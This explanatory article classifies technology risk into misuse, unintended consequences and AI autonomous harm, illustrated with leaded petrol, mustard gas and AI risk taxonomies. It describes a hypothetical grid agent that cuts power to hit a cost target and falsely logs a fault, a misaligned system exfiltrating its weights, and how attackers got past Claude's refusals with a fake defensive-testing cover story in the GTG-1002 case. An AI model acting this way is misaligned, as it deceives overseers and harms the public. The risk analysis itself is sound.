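# Three categories of technology risk: deliberate misuse, unintended consequences, and harm from a system's own choices

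## The three categories and the question that separates them

Technology risk is the possibility that a technology will harm people, property or the natural world. People often sort such harm by how it comes about. In misuse, a person uses a technology in order to cause harm, as when a burglar forces a door with a crowbar. An unintended consequence is a harm that no person or system aimed at, whether or not someone foresaw it, such as deafness in workers who stand beside a loud machine. For most of industrial history these two categories covered nearly every case, because machines did not choose their own actions. Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do, so researchers have described a third category, which can be called autonomous harm. Here the harm comes from an action that the system itself chose, against the intent of both its developer and its user.

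An agent is a system that selects actions for their expected effects and would act differently if those effects changed. A chess program fits this definition because it moves a rook for the position it expects to follow, and would move something else if it expected a different position. Words like "select" and "choose" here don't imply that the program is conscious or to blame for anything.

Safety engineers also distinguish between terms that people often use interchangeably. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, adopts definitions in which a hazard is a potential source of harm, an event is a change in circumstances, and a consequence is the event's effect on someone's objectives. Risk involves uncertainty, so people usually express it through possible events, their consequences and their likelihood. For example, software that can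 open the switches of an electricity grid is a hazard even when nothing goes wrong. If it causes a blackout, the blackout is an event, and a patient whose ventilator stops has suffered a harm. Chin generally treats a model's capabilities as the hazard, because the same capability can serve good ends or bad ones. One hazard can therefore lead to harm by several routes, and a list of hazards will not show which route a given harm took.

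### Intending a harm and foreseeing it

A person can foresee a harm without intending it. A workable test of intention is whether the plan would have failed without the harm. An engineer who dams a river to make electricity may know that the new lake will drown three farms, but she doesn't intend that harm, because her plan would still succeed if the water stopped short of the farmhouses. An army that floods the same valley to drown an enemy camp does intend the drowning, because its plan would fail if the flood missed the camp. This is true even if the army cares only about winning the war, since the drowning is its means of winning.

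Moral philosophers have long disputed how much the difference matters to blame. Defenders of the doctrine of double effect hold that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm on purpose. Critics reply that the farms are flooded just as badly in both cases and that the engineer should be held responsible for what she knew would happen.

Unintended consequences include both surprises and harms that someone foresaw and accepted. The drowned farms belong in this category even though the engineer had them marked on her map.

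### One power cut, three ways

Suppose a town loses power on a winter evening. An AI agent runs the local grid. It sets the load on each line and can open the switches.

In the intruder case, someone steals an operator's password and orders the agent to cut off the town's power. The agent carries out the order as it would a legitimate one. This is misuse because a person chose the blackout and used the agent to cause it.

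The overload case comes from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025). The paper's grid agent does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and burns it out. In the town's version, the maintenance record never reached the agent. The harm is an unintended consequence because the agent chose the load, but neither it nor any person chose the blackout.

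In the cost-target case, the utility has told the agent to keep the month's costs under a set figure. Power is expensive that evening, and the agent forecasts that costs will exceed the figure unless demand falls. It opens the switches to the town and logs an equipment fault. The harm is autonomous because no operator asked for this and the utility would have forbidden it.

The three evenings look the same from the street. They differ in who or what selected the harmful act, if anyone did. A person selected it in the intruder case, nobody did in the overload case, and the agent did in the cost-target case.

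The agent also selected an action in the overload case, but the two cases differ in what it expected the action to do. If the agent had the missing record, it would route the power along another line. In the cost-target case no record is missing. The forecast already includes a town without power, and the agent opens the switches because of that forecast. The false log entry supports this reading, since a cut made in error would not normally come with a matching false report. The agent doesn't need to have leaving people in the dark as a goal in itself, because the cut is its means to the target, as the drowning was the army's means to victory.

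### From misuse and accident to a third category

Discussions of AI risk long used only two categories. Chin notes that when intent is the issue, people often categorise a risk as either an accident or misuse. The intruder case is then misuse, and the other two are accidents because no human meant them to happen. "Accident" therefore covers both a burnt-out line and a concealed cut, although better maintenance records would have prevented only the burnt-out line.

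In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made an early attempt at a finer classification. His grid sorts systems by when they become dangerous (before or after deployment) and why. He listed four causes: people may make a system dangerous on purpose or by mistake, the environment may do it (for instance, when a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory), or the system may become dangerous "independently". The last category is a precursor of autonomous harm, but it is much narrower, because Yampolskiy defined internal causes as self-modifications originating in the system and had in mind an AI that rewrites itself to become more intelligent. He put goals misaligned with human values under "by mistake", as design errors. The agent in the cost-target case never rewrote itself, so it would fall under "by mistake" too, along with the overload. Yampolskiy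 thought deliberately malevolent design, which belongs under "on purpose", was the most important problem in AI safety.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, objected that this scheme presumes a single intention among a system's creators. When many systems from different makers interact, there may be no such intention. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, trading algorithms from various companies together knocked roughly a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. Critch and Russell borrowed the fault tree from safety engineering, a diagram that starts from the failure and branches on conditions until the branches cover every possibility. Their tree branches on whose actions led to the risk, whether those actors were unified and whether they acted deliberately. The first of their six types, diffusion of responsibility, includes much of what others call structural risk,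 which is harm that arises from incentives and interactions and that changing one actor's behaviour would not have prevented. The other five all refer to the intentions of the technology's creators, and are outcomes "bigger than expected", outcomes "worse than expected", wilful indifference, criminal weaponization and state weaponization. The tree has no branch for a system's own choice, and the cost-target case probably belongs under "worse than expected".

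In the same year, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) gave the category its own place in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which lists four sources of catastrophe: malicious use (labelled intentional), an AI race (environmental or structural), organizational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). These labels resemble Yampolskiy's columns, but some of them cover different things. "Environmental" now refers to competitive pressure rather than cosmic rays. "Internal" no longer requires a system that modifies itself, and covers AIs that push a flawed objective to an extreme, drift from their original goals, seek power or deceive their overseers. The cost-target agent does at least the first and last of these.

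Two years later, Shah and colleagues divided harm from the AI's own conduct into misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and mistakes, where the system did not know that harm would follow. (Misalignment in general is a system's tendency to act on goals or reasons that its developers would not endorse.) A framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, also from 2025, makes a similar distinction. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists the framework's four types as misuse, loss of control, accident and systemic risks. Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system operates outside anyone's ability to direct, correct or stop it. Grey and Segerie's *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further, keeping only misuse, misalignment and systemic risks as main categories and treating accidents as an amplifier that makes all three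 more likely and more severe.

The field has not settled on this, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert assessment of general-purpose AI, groups risks under three headings: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions is the old accident category divided into two subsections, "reliability challenges" and loss of control. The law blog Inside Privacy, in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, describes malfunctions as cases in which AI systems fail or operate outside intended parameters. Both the overload and the cost-target case fit that description.

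| Scheme | What it sorts by | Where a system's own choice falls |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy, 2015 | Cause of the danger, and whether it arose before or after deployment | "Independently" if the system modified itself; otherwise mostly "by mistake" |
| Critch and Russell, 2023 | Accountability: whose actions, whether unified, whether deliberate | No branch of its own; most naturally "worse than expected" |
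| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | Source of catastrophic risk | Rogue AIs, the "internal" cause |
| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Features that call for different mitigations, such as which actor has bad intent | Misalignment, apart from mistakes |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use, malfunction or wider effects on society | Loss of control, within malfunctions |

These categories can overlap. Yampolskiy remarked that most of the problems he listed could appear in several categories. Shah and colleagues describe their four areas as neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. Their example, which would be both misuse and misalignment, is a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

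### How the MIT repository codes cause and intent

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland maintain the AI Risk Repository, a database that gives the broadest view of how writers attribute AI risk. It opened in August 2024 with about 770 risk categories from 43 documents. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) now reports 1,725 categories from 74 documents.

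The team began with Yampolskiy's scheme and revised it until it fitted their sample of risks. The important change was to record entity and intent separately. Entity records whether the risk is caused by a decision or action of a human or an AI system. Intent records whether the outcome was expected or unexpected in the pursuit of a goal. Yampolskiy had combined the two in a single row of causes, whereas the repository can class a risk as both "AI" and "intentional".

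The team had enough information to code 1,480 of the risks this way. They attributed 42% to AI systems, 38% to humans and 20% to neither clearly, often because the risk arises from the interaction of the two. Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35%, and intent was unclear in the other 30%. Most risks (62%) arise after deployment.

Each of the three power cuts fits a cell in this scheme. The intruder case is human, intentional and post-deployment, the most common combination at 18%. The overload case is AI, unintentional and post-deployment, which comes next at 14%. The cost-target case is AI, intentional and post-deployment, at 5%. Including other timings, intentional AI-caused risks total between 8% and 10%. For a larger group, at least 12%, the source documents attribute the risk to an AI system but don't make clear whether the outcome was expected, which is what separates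 a mistake from a choice.

These figures are shares of risk descriptions, and they don't measure how often each kind of harm happens or how bad it is. A document that splits deception into five sub-risks can add five entries. A single reviewer coded each risk, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would code them the same way. The shares also change as the collection changes. AI systems accounted for 51% of the risks when the database launched and humans for 34%, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. The AI share has since fallen, but this isn't evidence that the systems have become better behaved.

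The repository also defines "intentional" more broadly than ordinary usage does, counting any expected outcome. It would therefore classify the flooding from the engineer's dam as intentional, although she did not aim to flood the farms. As a result, the 18% for humans combines misuse with side effects that people foresaw and accepted. An AI system that expected a blackout only as a by-product of its plan would likewise be grouped with the cost-target case.

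Chin also codes entity and intent separately. For a sudden loss of control to a superintelligent AI, he codes the entity as "AI" but the intent as "variable". He argues that such a catastrophe requires a system competent enough to make and carry out plans, but not one that intends the result. If he is right, defining the third category as harm that an AI aims to cause would exclude some of the worst cases people have in mind. Many of them would still be included if the category were defined by whether the AI chose the act.

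### Cause, culpability and remedy

These schemes differ partly because they serve different purposes. Yampolskiy sorts by cause, and so do Grey and Segerie. Critch and Russell sort by accountability, which is closer to culpability. Shah and colleagues sort by remedy, grouping pathways to harm that similar mitigations would address.

The cost-target case shows how much these can differ. The agent opened the switches, opening them helped meet the target, and some manager wrote the target without a rule that the town must keep its supply. All three are real causes, so the classification depends on how far back one traces them. Yampolskiy traces the harm to the design error and classifies the case as a mistake. Asking who or what selected the harmful act leads to the agent instead.

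Sorting the cases by culpability groups them differently. Choosing in the functional sense doesn't make the agent blameworthy, so the question is whether anyone at the utility knew that the target was dangerous. Much the same question applies to whoever failed to pass on the maintenance record in the overload case. The agent and overload cases are therefore both possible negligence, while the intruder case is a crime.

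Sorting the cases by remedy changes the grouping again. For misaligned systems, Shah and colleagues propose treating the AI as an untrusted insider, monitoring it and limiting what it can access. A rule that no single command may black out a town would have stopped both the cost-target agent and the intruder. For mistakes, they recommend better capabilities, staged deployment and "shields" that verify the safety of each action. This separates the overload from the other two cases, though a good shield might catch all three.

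The question of who or what chose the act is about cause. Answering it doesn't settle who should pay for the spoiled food in the town's freezers or which safeguards the utility should buy first.

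## Deliberate misuse

Misuse has three conditions: a person has a harmful aim, the technology serves that aim, and harm follows from its use. A driver who deliberately runs down a rival meets all three. If his car stalls before it reaches the rival, he has only attempted misuse, because no harm followed. The harm can also be a means to something else, such as a fraudster's profit.

Reckless use differs from deliberate misuse because the user does not aim to cause harm. A driver who speeds past a school knows he might hit a child, but he hopes he won't, and hitting one would not help him get where he is going. Any harm he causes is an unintended consequence, even though he foresaw the risk and a court may punish him severely.

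Using a product outside its instructions can be harmless, as when people open paint tins with screwdrivers or stand on chairs to change light bulbs. In product law, such use is "reasonably foreseeable misuse" if the provider should have expected it, even if the user means well. Someone can also follow the instructions exactly and still intend harm, as when a forger uses a printer according to its manual.

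Misuse differs from an attack, which targets the technology itself. A thief who cuts the copper cable out of a railway signal damages the railway but doesn't use the signal to hurt anyone. One crime can include both an attack and misuse. When the intruder cut the power, stealing the operator's password was an attack on the utility's system, and ordering the blackout was misuse of the grid agent.

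### Mustard gas and dynamite

Mustard gas doesn't fit the word "misuse", which suggests that someone has departed from a technology's proper use. Chemists made it long before anyone fought with it. *A 39 Year mortality study of survivors exposed to sulfur mustard agent* dates the first synthesis to 1822 and the first reliable method for making it pure to 1886. The Changing Lanes newsletter essay *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024) describes a 1913 accident in Berlin in which a flask broke and its contents injured an English scientist's leg so badly that he spent two months in hospital.

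Four years later the German army fired the same kind of chemical at Allied troops near Ypres. In a 1920 paper, reprinted in part in *Wisdom from the past*, doctors at a British military hospital recorded 67 early casualties from July 1917. Fifty-three of the men had used gas helmets, which could not protect the rest of the body from a chemical that blisters skin.

The broken flask was an accident and the shelling was deliberate, but "misuse" is an odd word for what the army did with the gas. *Wound Healing of Cutaneous Sulfur Mustard Injuries*, a medical review, notes that sulfur mustard has no peacetime industrial uses. The chemists who developed it for the war meant it to injure soldiers, and it did. The shelling at Ypres was not misuse if the word means departing from the makers' purpose, but it meets all three conditions if the word means use with a harmful aim.

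If misuse is defined by harmful aim, it includes a soldier shooting an invader, which few people would call misuse. The category describes how a harm came about, whether or not the harm was justified. "Deliberate harmful use" would be a more accurate name, but "misuse" is the established term.

According to Changing Lanes, Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for peaceful use in demolition and tunnelling. He had found that mixing nitroglycerin with diatomaceous earth, a powder of fossilised algae, made it stable. Three years later the Prussian army was using dynamite to destroy French fortifications, and terrorists began using it in the same decade.

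Whether a use of dynamite is misuse depends on the aim of the person who sets it off. Identical charges can open a railway tunnel or breach a fort, so examining the dynamite won't show which is misuse. Nobel's intentions don't settle the matter either, because he had both uses in mind. He wanted a tool for builders, but he also hoped the weapon would frighten people, and predicted that armies able to destroy each other in an instant would keep the peace.

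### When the developer wants the harm

Many AI companies think about misuse from the developer's point of view. Shah and colleagues, for example, define it as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm "against the intent of the developer". This definition suits their aim of grouping harms by how to address them.

But suppose an army trains its own model to shut down a neighbouring country's hospitals, and then orders it to do so. Under this definition the attack isn't misuse, because the army is both user and developer and wanted the harm in both roles. It isn't misalignment or a mistake either, because the model did what its developer wanted, and it isn't a structural risk, because one actor could have prevented it by behaving differently. The paper's four areas therefore don't cover this deliberate harm, though Shah and colleagues never claimed they were exhaustive.

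The gap also appears in real operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and links to Russian espionage, used a custom set of malicious programs to steal passwords and take over accounts. It also used Claude to modify those programs when security products detected them. A definition of misuse based on the developer's intent covers the group's use of Claude, which went against Anthropic's intent, but not its use of the malicious programs, which did what their developers wanted.

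Defining misuse by harmful aim closes the gap, because the definition depends on what the user was trying to do, regardless of whether the developer approved. It also excludes some cases that the developer would forbid. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* describes a researcher in a region where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The researcher got around the restriction and spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. This broke the company's rules. But such research can inform pandemic preparations as well as a weapons programme, so the breach alone doesn't prove a harmful aim.

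The drawback of defining deliberate misuse by a person's aims is that aims are hard to observe. A company can check whether a request breaks its terms of use, but it can only infer what the person wants. Developers will probably keep using their own rules as a proxy, which is reasonable as long as nobody assumes that breaking those rules is the same as deliberate misuse.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

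Misuse becomes harder to recognise when the technology carries out most of the tasks itself. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

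The attackers built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and connected it to standard security tools such as network scanners and password crackers. The framework divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and assigned them to several instances of Claude. Claude is trained to refuse such work, so the attackers claimed to be employees of cybersecurity firms running defensive tests.

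Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In a shorter account published with the report, Anthropic puts human involvement at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign. The work was divided roughly as follows.

| Stage | Claude's work | People's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Very little | Which organisations to attack |
| Break-in | Mapping networks, finding weaknesses, writing and testing attack code | Whether to move from scouting to attack |
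| Spread | Collecting stolen credentials and testing what they opened | Whether to use the credentials to go deeper |
| Theft | Searching databases and sorting the contents by intelligence value | Which data to take and keep |

In one example from the report, Claude worked on a break-in for one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

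Which of the three categories a harm belongs to depends on who or what chose the harmful act, not on the system's autonomy, meaning how much it does without human intervention. A homing torpedo steers itself towards a ship, but the crew that fired it chose to sink the ship. Claude was an agent and selected many things during the campaign, such as which weakness to try and which credentials to test on which server, but these selections served break-ins that people had chosen and approved. The campaign would still be misuse even if the AI's share of the work rose to 99%. If Claude had gone on to raid a company that no operator had picked, against the operators' wishes, that raid could count as autonomous harm.

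The cover story doesn't change the category either. If Claude had known the full plan and continued, Anthropic would have had a serious problem with the model's training, but the operators' aim would have been the same.

Outsiders questioned much of Anthropic's account. In the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*, Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender complained that the report made bold claims without verifiable evidence. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, cited in heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let other defenders look for the same intruders. According to the BBC, Anthropic had not explained how it connected the hackers to the Chinese government, and the Chinese embassy in the US denied involvement.

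Others doubted how autonomous the attacks were. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, said the campaign looked like "a hybrid model" under human direction. She pointed to Claude's errors. By Anthropic's own account, it sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thought the attacks were trivial but found it new and frightening that an AI had coordinated them. Motives were also questioned. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, telling a US senator that he was being manipulated by people who wanted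 "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour their own companies.

The complaint about evidence is fair, because the 80 to 90% figure is Anthropic's estimate from activity on its own service, and outsiders can't check it without the underlying data. Doubts about whether AI can do this much of an attack are less convincing now. Anthropic's 2026 report says that GTG-1002's operating model has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. It also says AI agents did nearly all the work in a theft of login tokens from more than 40 corporate customers, which took about 34 hours. These claims are also Anthropic's own, although Microsoft separately published a report on a hotel Wi-Fi technique that GTG-20006 used.

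The dispute makes little difference to how GTG-1002 should be classified. Critics of the autonomy claim think people did more of the work than Anthropic says, which would make the campaign a more obvious case of misuse. In the 2026 cases, too, Anthropic found that people set the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen.

### Controlling access and deterring people

Societies can limit misuse by keeping dangerous technology away from people who would use it to do harm. Mustard gas is a relatively simple case for this approach, because a total ban costs industry nothing. But the 1925 international ban on using chemical weapons didn't end their use. *Wound Healing of Cutaneous Sulfur Mustard Injuries* lists evidence or allegations of later use by several states, including Italy in Ethiopia in 1936 and Iraq against Iran in the 1980s. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also banned production,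 so that governments would have no stock to use.

A total ban on dynamite would also have stopped its use in tunnelling. Governments can license such a technology instead, but licensing can also obstruct people who need it for defence. Changing Lanes says that France required licences to produce explosives, and that the necessary business arrangements were incomplete when the Prussians attacked in 1870.

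Like dynamite, AI models can be both useful and dangerous. Shah and colleagues note that many dangerous capabilities also have legitimate uses, so they try to block only the misuse. They propose testing whether a model can cause severe harm. If it can, the developer should train it to refuse harmful requests, restrict the dangerous capabilities to vetted users and protect the model's weights from theft. Removing the capability altogether would be simpler, but they say this has "remained elusive technically" and might damage legitimate uses.

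Some people will get past these limits, so detection matters too. Checking requests one at a time isn't enough. In the GTG-1002 operation, each task looked innocent, and the sustained pattern eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. But a ban works only if the account belongs to the attacker. In one of the 2026 cases, criminals stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

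Punishing an attacker requires identifying and catching him, which is difficult when the suspect works for a foreign state that denies involvement. A credible threat of punishment can deter misuse. Defenders can also deter an attack by making it harder to carry out or more likely to fail. Shah and colleagues suggest using AI to patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure quickly, so that an attacker with a capable model still achieves little. But AI can also weaken this kind of deterrence. Attackers once had to rebuild their tools by hand whenever defenders learned to recognise them, but the AI agents used by the group GTG-20006 were designed to keep rewriting its malware until security products no longer flagged it.

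All these controls depend on there being a person behind the harm who can be denied the means or deterred. That is not always fully possible, because publicly available attack frameworks make it harder to deny anyone the means, and a government may protect its hackers from punishment. Misuse is also a strategic risk, meaning that the people behind it adapt to the defences against them. Shah and colleagues therefore want to give the teams that test a model's safeguards extra advantages, such as full knowledge of how those safeguards work, because a real attacker might put in far more effort than a tester.

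## Unintended consequences of leaded petrol and pesticides

Controls on misuse are aimed at people who intend harm. When the harm is unintended, it matters more what the people who made, sold and approved the technology knew about its effects.

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of why plans have unintended results. He named five sources. The first is ignorance, where people don't know enough to predict a result. The second is error, where they reason badly, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. The third, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", is wanting an immediate result so much that they don't consider any others. The fourth is basic values that require an action regardless of its consequences. The fifth is public prediction, which can change what people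 do so that the predicted result doesn't happen. Merton's example was Marx's forecast that workers would grow steadily poorer. He argued that the forecast helped unions to spread, and that the unions slowed the process.

Unintended harm includes more than unanticipated harm. It can be harm that nobody could have foreseen with the knowledge of the day. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), for example, came into use around 1930 as refrigerants that neither burned nor poisoned people, and chemists didn't work out until 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. It can also be harm that a competent check would have revealed, but that nobody checked for. And it can be harm that people foresaw and accepted, as when engineers build a dam knowing it will flood farms. Most people would call the CFCs bad luck and the unchecked hazard negligence. Building the dam is a decision to impose harm on others, which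 may or may not be justified.

Thomas Midgley, the chemist who developed CFCs, had earlier developed leaded petrol. In that case people already knew a great deal about the hazard.

### The launch in 1923 and the conference of 1925

In a petrol engine, a piston compresses a mixture of fuel and air before a spark lights it. Compressing the mixture more gets more work out of the same fuel, but it also makes ordinary petrol burn too abruptly, causing a hammering noise called knock. According to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), Charles Kettering, the head of research at General Motors (GM), said that fuel burned at sixty to seventy times the normal rate during knock. GM was selling fewer cars than Ford and wanted to offer a more powerful engine, so it needed an additive that would stop the knock.

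In December 1921, Midgley's laboratory at GM identified tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, as a petrol additive. Kovarik (2005) says in *ETHYL* that two to four grams were enough for a gallon of petrol and cost about a penny. Midgley later calculated that GM could capture a fifth of the American petrol market and make about $36 million a year.

Scientists warned about leaded petrol before it went on sale in February 1923. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, describe a letter of October 1922 in which the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang at street level on busy roads. When the Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked the industry about the danger, Midgley replied that GM had considered it seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He was still confident that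 the average street would have too little lead to detect.

The first known victims were the workers who made the additive. In October 1924, men at a Standard Oil plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and turn violent, and five died within a week. Kovarik counts at least 19 deaths at the three sites that handled the additive, while Needleman and Gee put the total at about a dozen. The companies blamed the workers' carelessness, and Midgley poured the additive over his hands in front of reporters to persuade them it was harmless. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol.

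The government's evidence at this point came from the Bureau of Mines, which had exposed animals to exhaust fumes and thought the danger to the public was remote. GM had paid for the experiments under a contract that gave it control over the results and their release. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard doctor and the country's leading expert on lead, objected that the bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up in them the way it would in a street.

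Surgeon General Hugh Cumming called a conference on leaded petrol, which met in Washington on 20 May 1925 for less than seven hours. He said that no federal law gave his service power over the lead additive, but that he had been assured legal force would be unnecessary if it proved harmful. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Hamilton pointed out that a company can control conditions inside a factory, but nobody can control them across a whole country. Frank Howard spoke for Ethyl, the company that GM and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive. He called it an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. His argument shifted the burden of proof to the doctors, who had wanted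 the industry to prove its product safe.

Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of medical experts investigated. The committee had about seven months and studied 252 people, including drivers and garage workers. It found damage to some red blood cells but no obvious poisoning. To estimate how much lead reached the streets, it relied on a test by Ethyl's laboratory, which had concluded that about 70% of the lead stayed inside the engine. Kovarik objects that the engine had run for only 1,000 hours. An engine can't store lead indefinitely, so more would have come out of the exhaust later.

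In January 1926 the committee reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged the government to continue the research. The government did not, and for roughly the next 40 years the companies that sold the additive paid for nearly all the research on it.

The companies also claimed that nothing else would stop the knock. Midgley knew otherwise, since in 1921 he had driven to an engineers' meeting on petrol mixed with 30% alcohol and praised the fuel there. He objected to alcohol because of its price. He estimated that making it from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon, although Ford later told a member of the committee that 10 to 20 cents was possible. Lead was probably the cheapest way to stop the knock in 1925, and it was certainly the one that GM and its partners stood to profit from most.

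### Kehoe, Patterson and the phase-outs

Most of the industry's research came from Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, who also ran a university laboratory that the companies had paid for. Kehoe compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with others at the same plant who didn't. He found lead in both groups and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and therefore harmless. Critics objected that everyone at the plant had been breathing the fumes. Kehoe then looked for an unexposed group in a farming village outside Mexico City, found lead there too, and took this as confirmation. He argued that the body got rid of lead about as fast as it took it in, and that nobody came to harm below a threshold. His threshold for children was 60 micrograms per decilitre of blood.

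The geochemist Clair Patterson found the flaw while trying to establish the age of the Earth. He needed to measure tiny amounts of lead in meteorites, but lead from the air, clothing and his own hair kept getting into his samples. After learning to keep it out, he measured lead in deep-sea fish, mummies and Greenland ice, including layers from before the industrial revolution. In a 1965 article, he estimated that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Pollution had reached Kehoe's Mexican villagers too, so the lead in their bodies was not a measure of the natural level.

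Kehoe reviewed Patterson's article before publication and recommended printing it so that other scientists could demolish it. Patterson lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and trustees of his university asked for his dismissal. Other scientists checked his measurements and confirmed them.

American regulators restricted lead in petrol to protect both catalytic converters and public health. The Clean Air Act of 1970 forced carmakers to cut other pollutants. GM chose to do this with the catalytic converter, which contains platinum that lead ruins. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) feared that lead would return if someone invented a converter that tolerated it, so in 1973 it also limited lead in petrol on health grounds. Ethyl and DuPont sued and won, but an appeal court restored the limits in 1976, holding that regulators may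 act to prevent a harm before it happens. The United States finished its phase-out in 1995.

Germany limited lead in petrol in 1972, and most of western Europe stopped selling leaded petrol by 2000. In July 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars. Small piston-engined aircraft could still use leaded fuel.

### How much harm leaded petrol did

Kehoe and his opponents disagreed about harm too slight for a doctor to see in any one patient. To look for it, the paediatrician Herbert Needleman and his colleagues measured lead in children's milk teeth, which retain lead from past exposure after it has left the blood. They collected teeth from more than 2,000 children and reported in 1979 that children with more lead in their teeth scored about five points lower on IQ tests.

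A five-point drop in average IQ has large effects at the extremes, though the industry called the loss small, and for one child it might be. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3% of people score below 70. If the average falls to 95 and the spread stays the same, that share rises to about 4.8%, and the share above 130 drops from 2.3% to about 1%.

In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (2022), McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had grown up with more than five micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, and that the population had lost about 824 million IQ points to lead exposure, or 2.6 per person. They estimated that people born in the late 1960s had lost the most, about six points each.

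These figures come from a model. National blood surveys began only in 1976, so the researchers estimated earlier exposure from how much leaded petrol Americans had burned. Some of the lead also came from paint and other sources.

From 1976 to 1980 refiners halved the lead they put into American petrol, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. The average for American children fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000. Food companies were also giving up lead solder in those years, so petrol doesn't account for the whole drop. But researchers had traced lead from petrol more directly in northern Italy, where refiners switched to lead with a distinctive mix of isotopes and the same mix then appeared in people's blood.

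### What people knew about leaded petrol

The loss of a few IQ points at low levels of lead comes closest to being unforeseeable, because nobody in 1923 had the methods to detect it. But scientists who knew what lead did to printers and painters had warned GM that lead dust from exhausts would slowly poison people in the streets. The harm was foreseeable even if the exact injury wasn't, and GM hadn't run the experiments that would have tested for it.

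By 1925 at least one official foresaw the harm and accepted it. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department, who was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, told the conference that 27 months of public use would have revealed any poisonings. A week earlier he had written privately that he could agree with a colleague who wanted lead kept away from the public, but that human progress couldn't continue under such restrictions. In Merton's terms, his public argument was an error, because it treated the absence of quick poisonings as proof that there would be no slow ones, while his private reason was closer to the category of basic values.

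It is harder to say when the companies, which at first had not looked for harm, came to know of it. They could hardly plead ignorance after Patterson's article and the Senate hearings of 1966, although Kehoe may have believed his own theory to the end. Needleman recalled a dinner in the 1970s at which a DuPont representative told him that the company wouldn't spend $100 million on finding a safer additive because its economists expected petrol sales to level off. This is one man's memory of a conversation over wine, and Needleman was in a long fight with the industry. Better evidence comes from 2010, by which time everyone in the trade must have known what lead did to children. That year the additive maker Innospec, formerly Octel, pleaded guilty to bribing officials so that it could keep selling the lead additive, in a British court over Indonesia and in an American one over Iraq.

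Even then, the harm was unintended, because Octel's plan to sell its additive would have worked just as well if the lead had hurt nobody. An unintended harm can still involve serious wrongdoing.

### DDT and neonicotinoids

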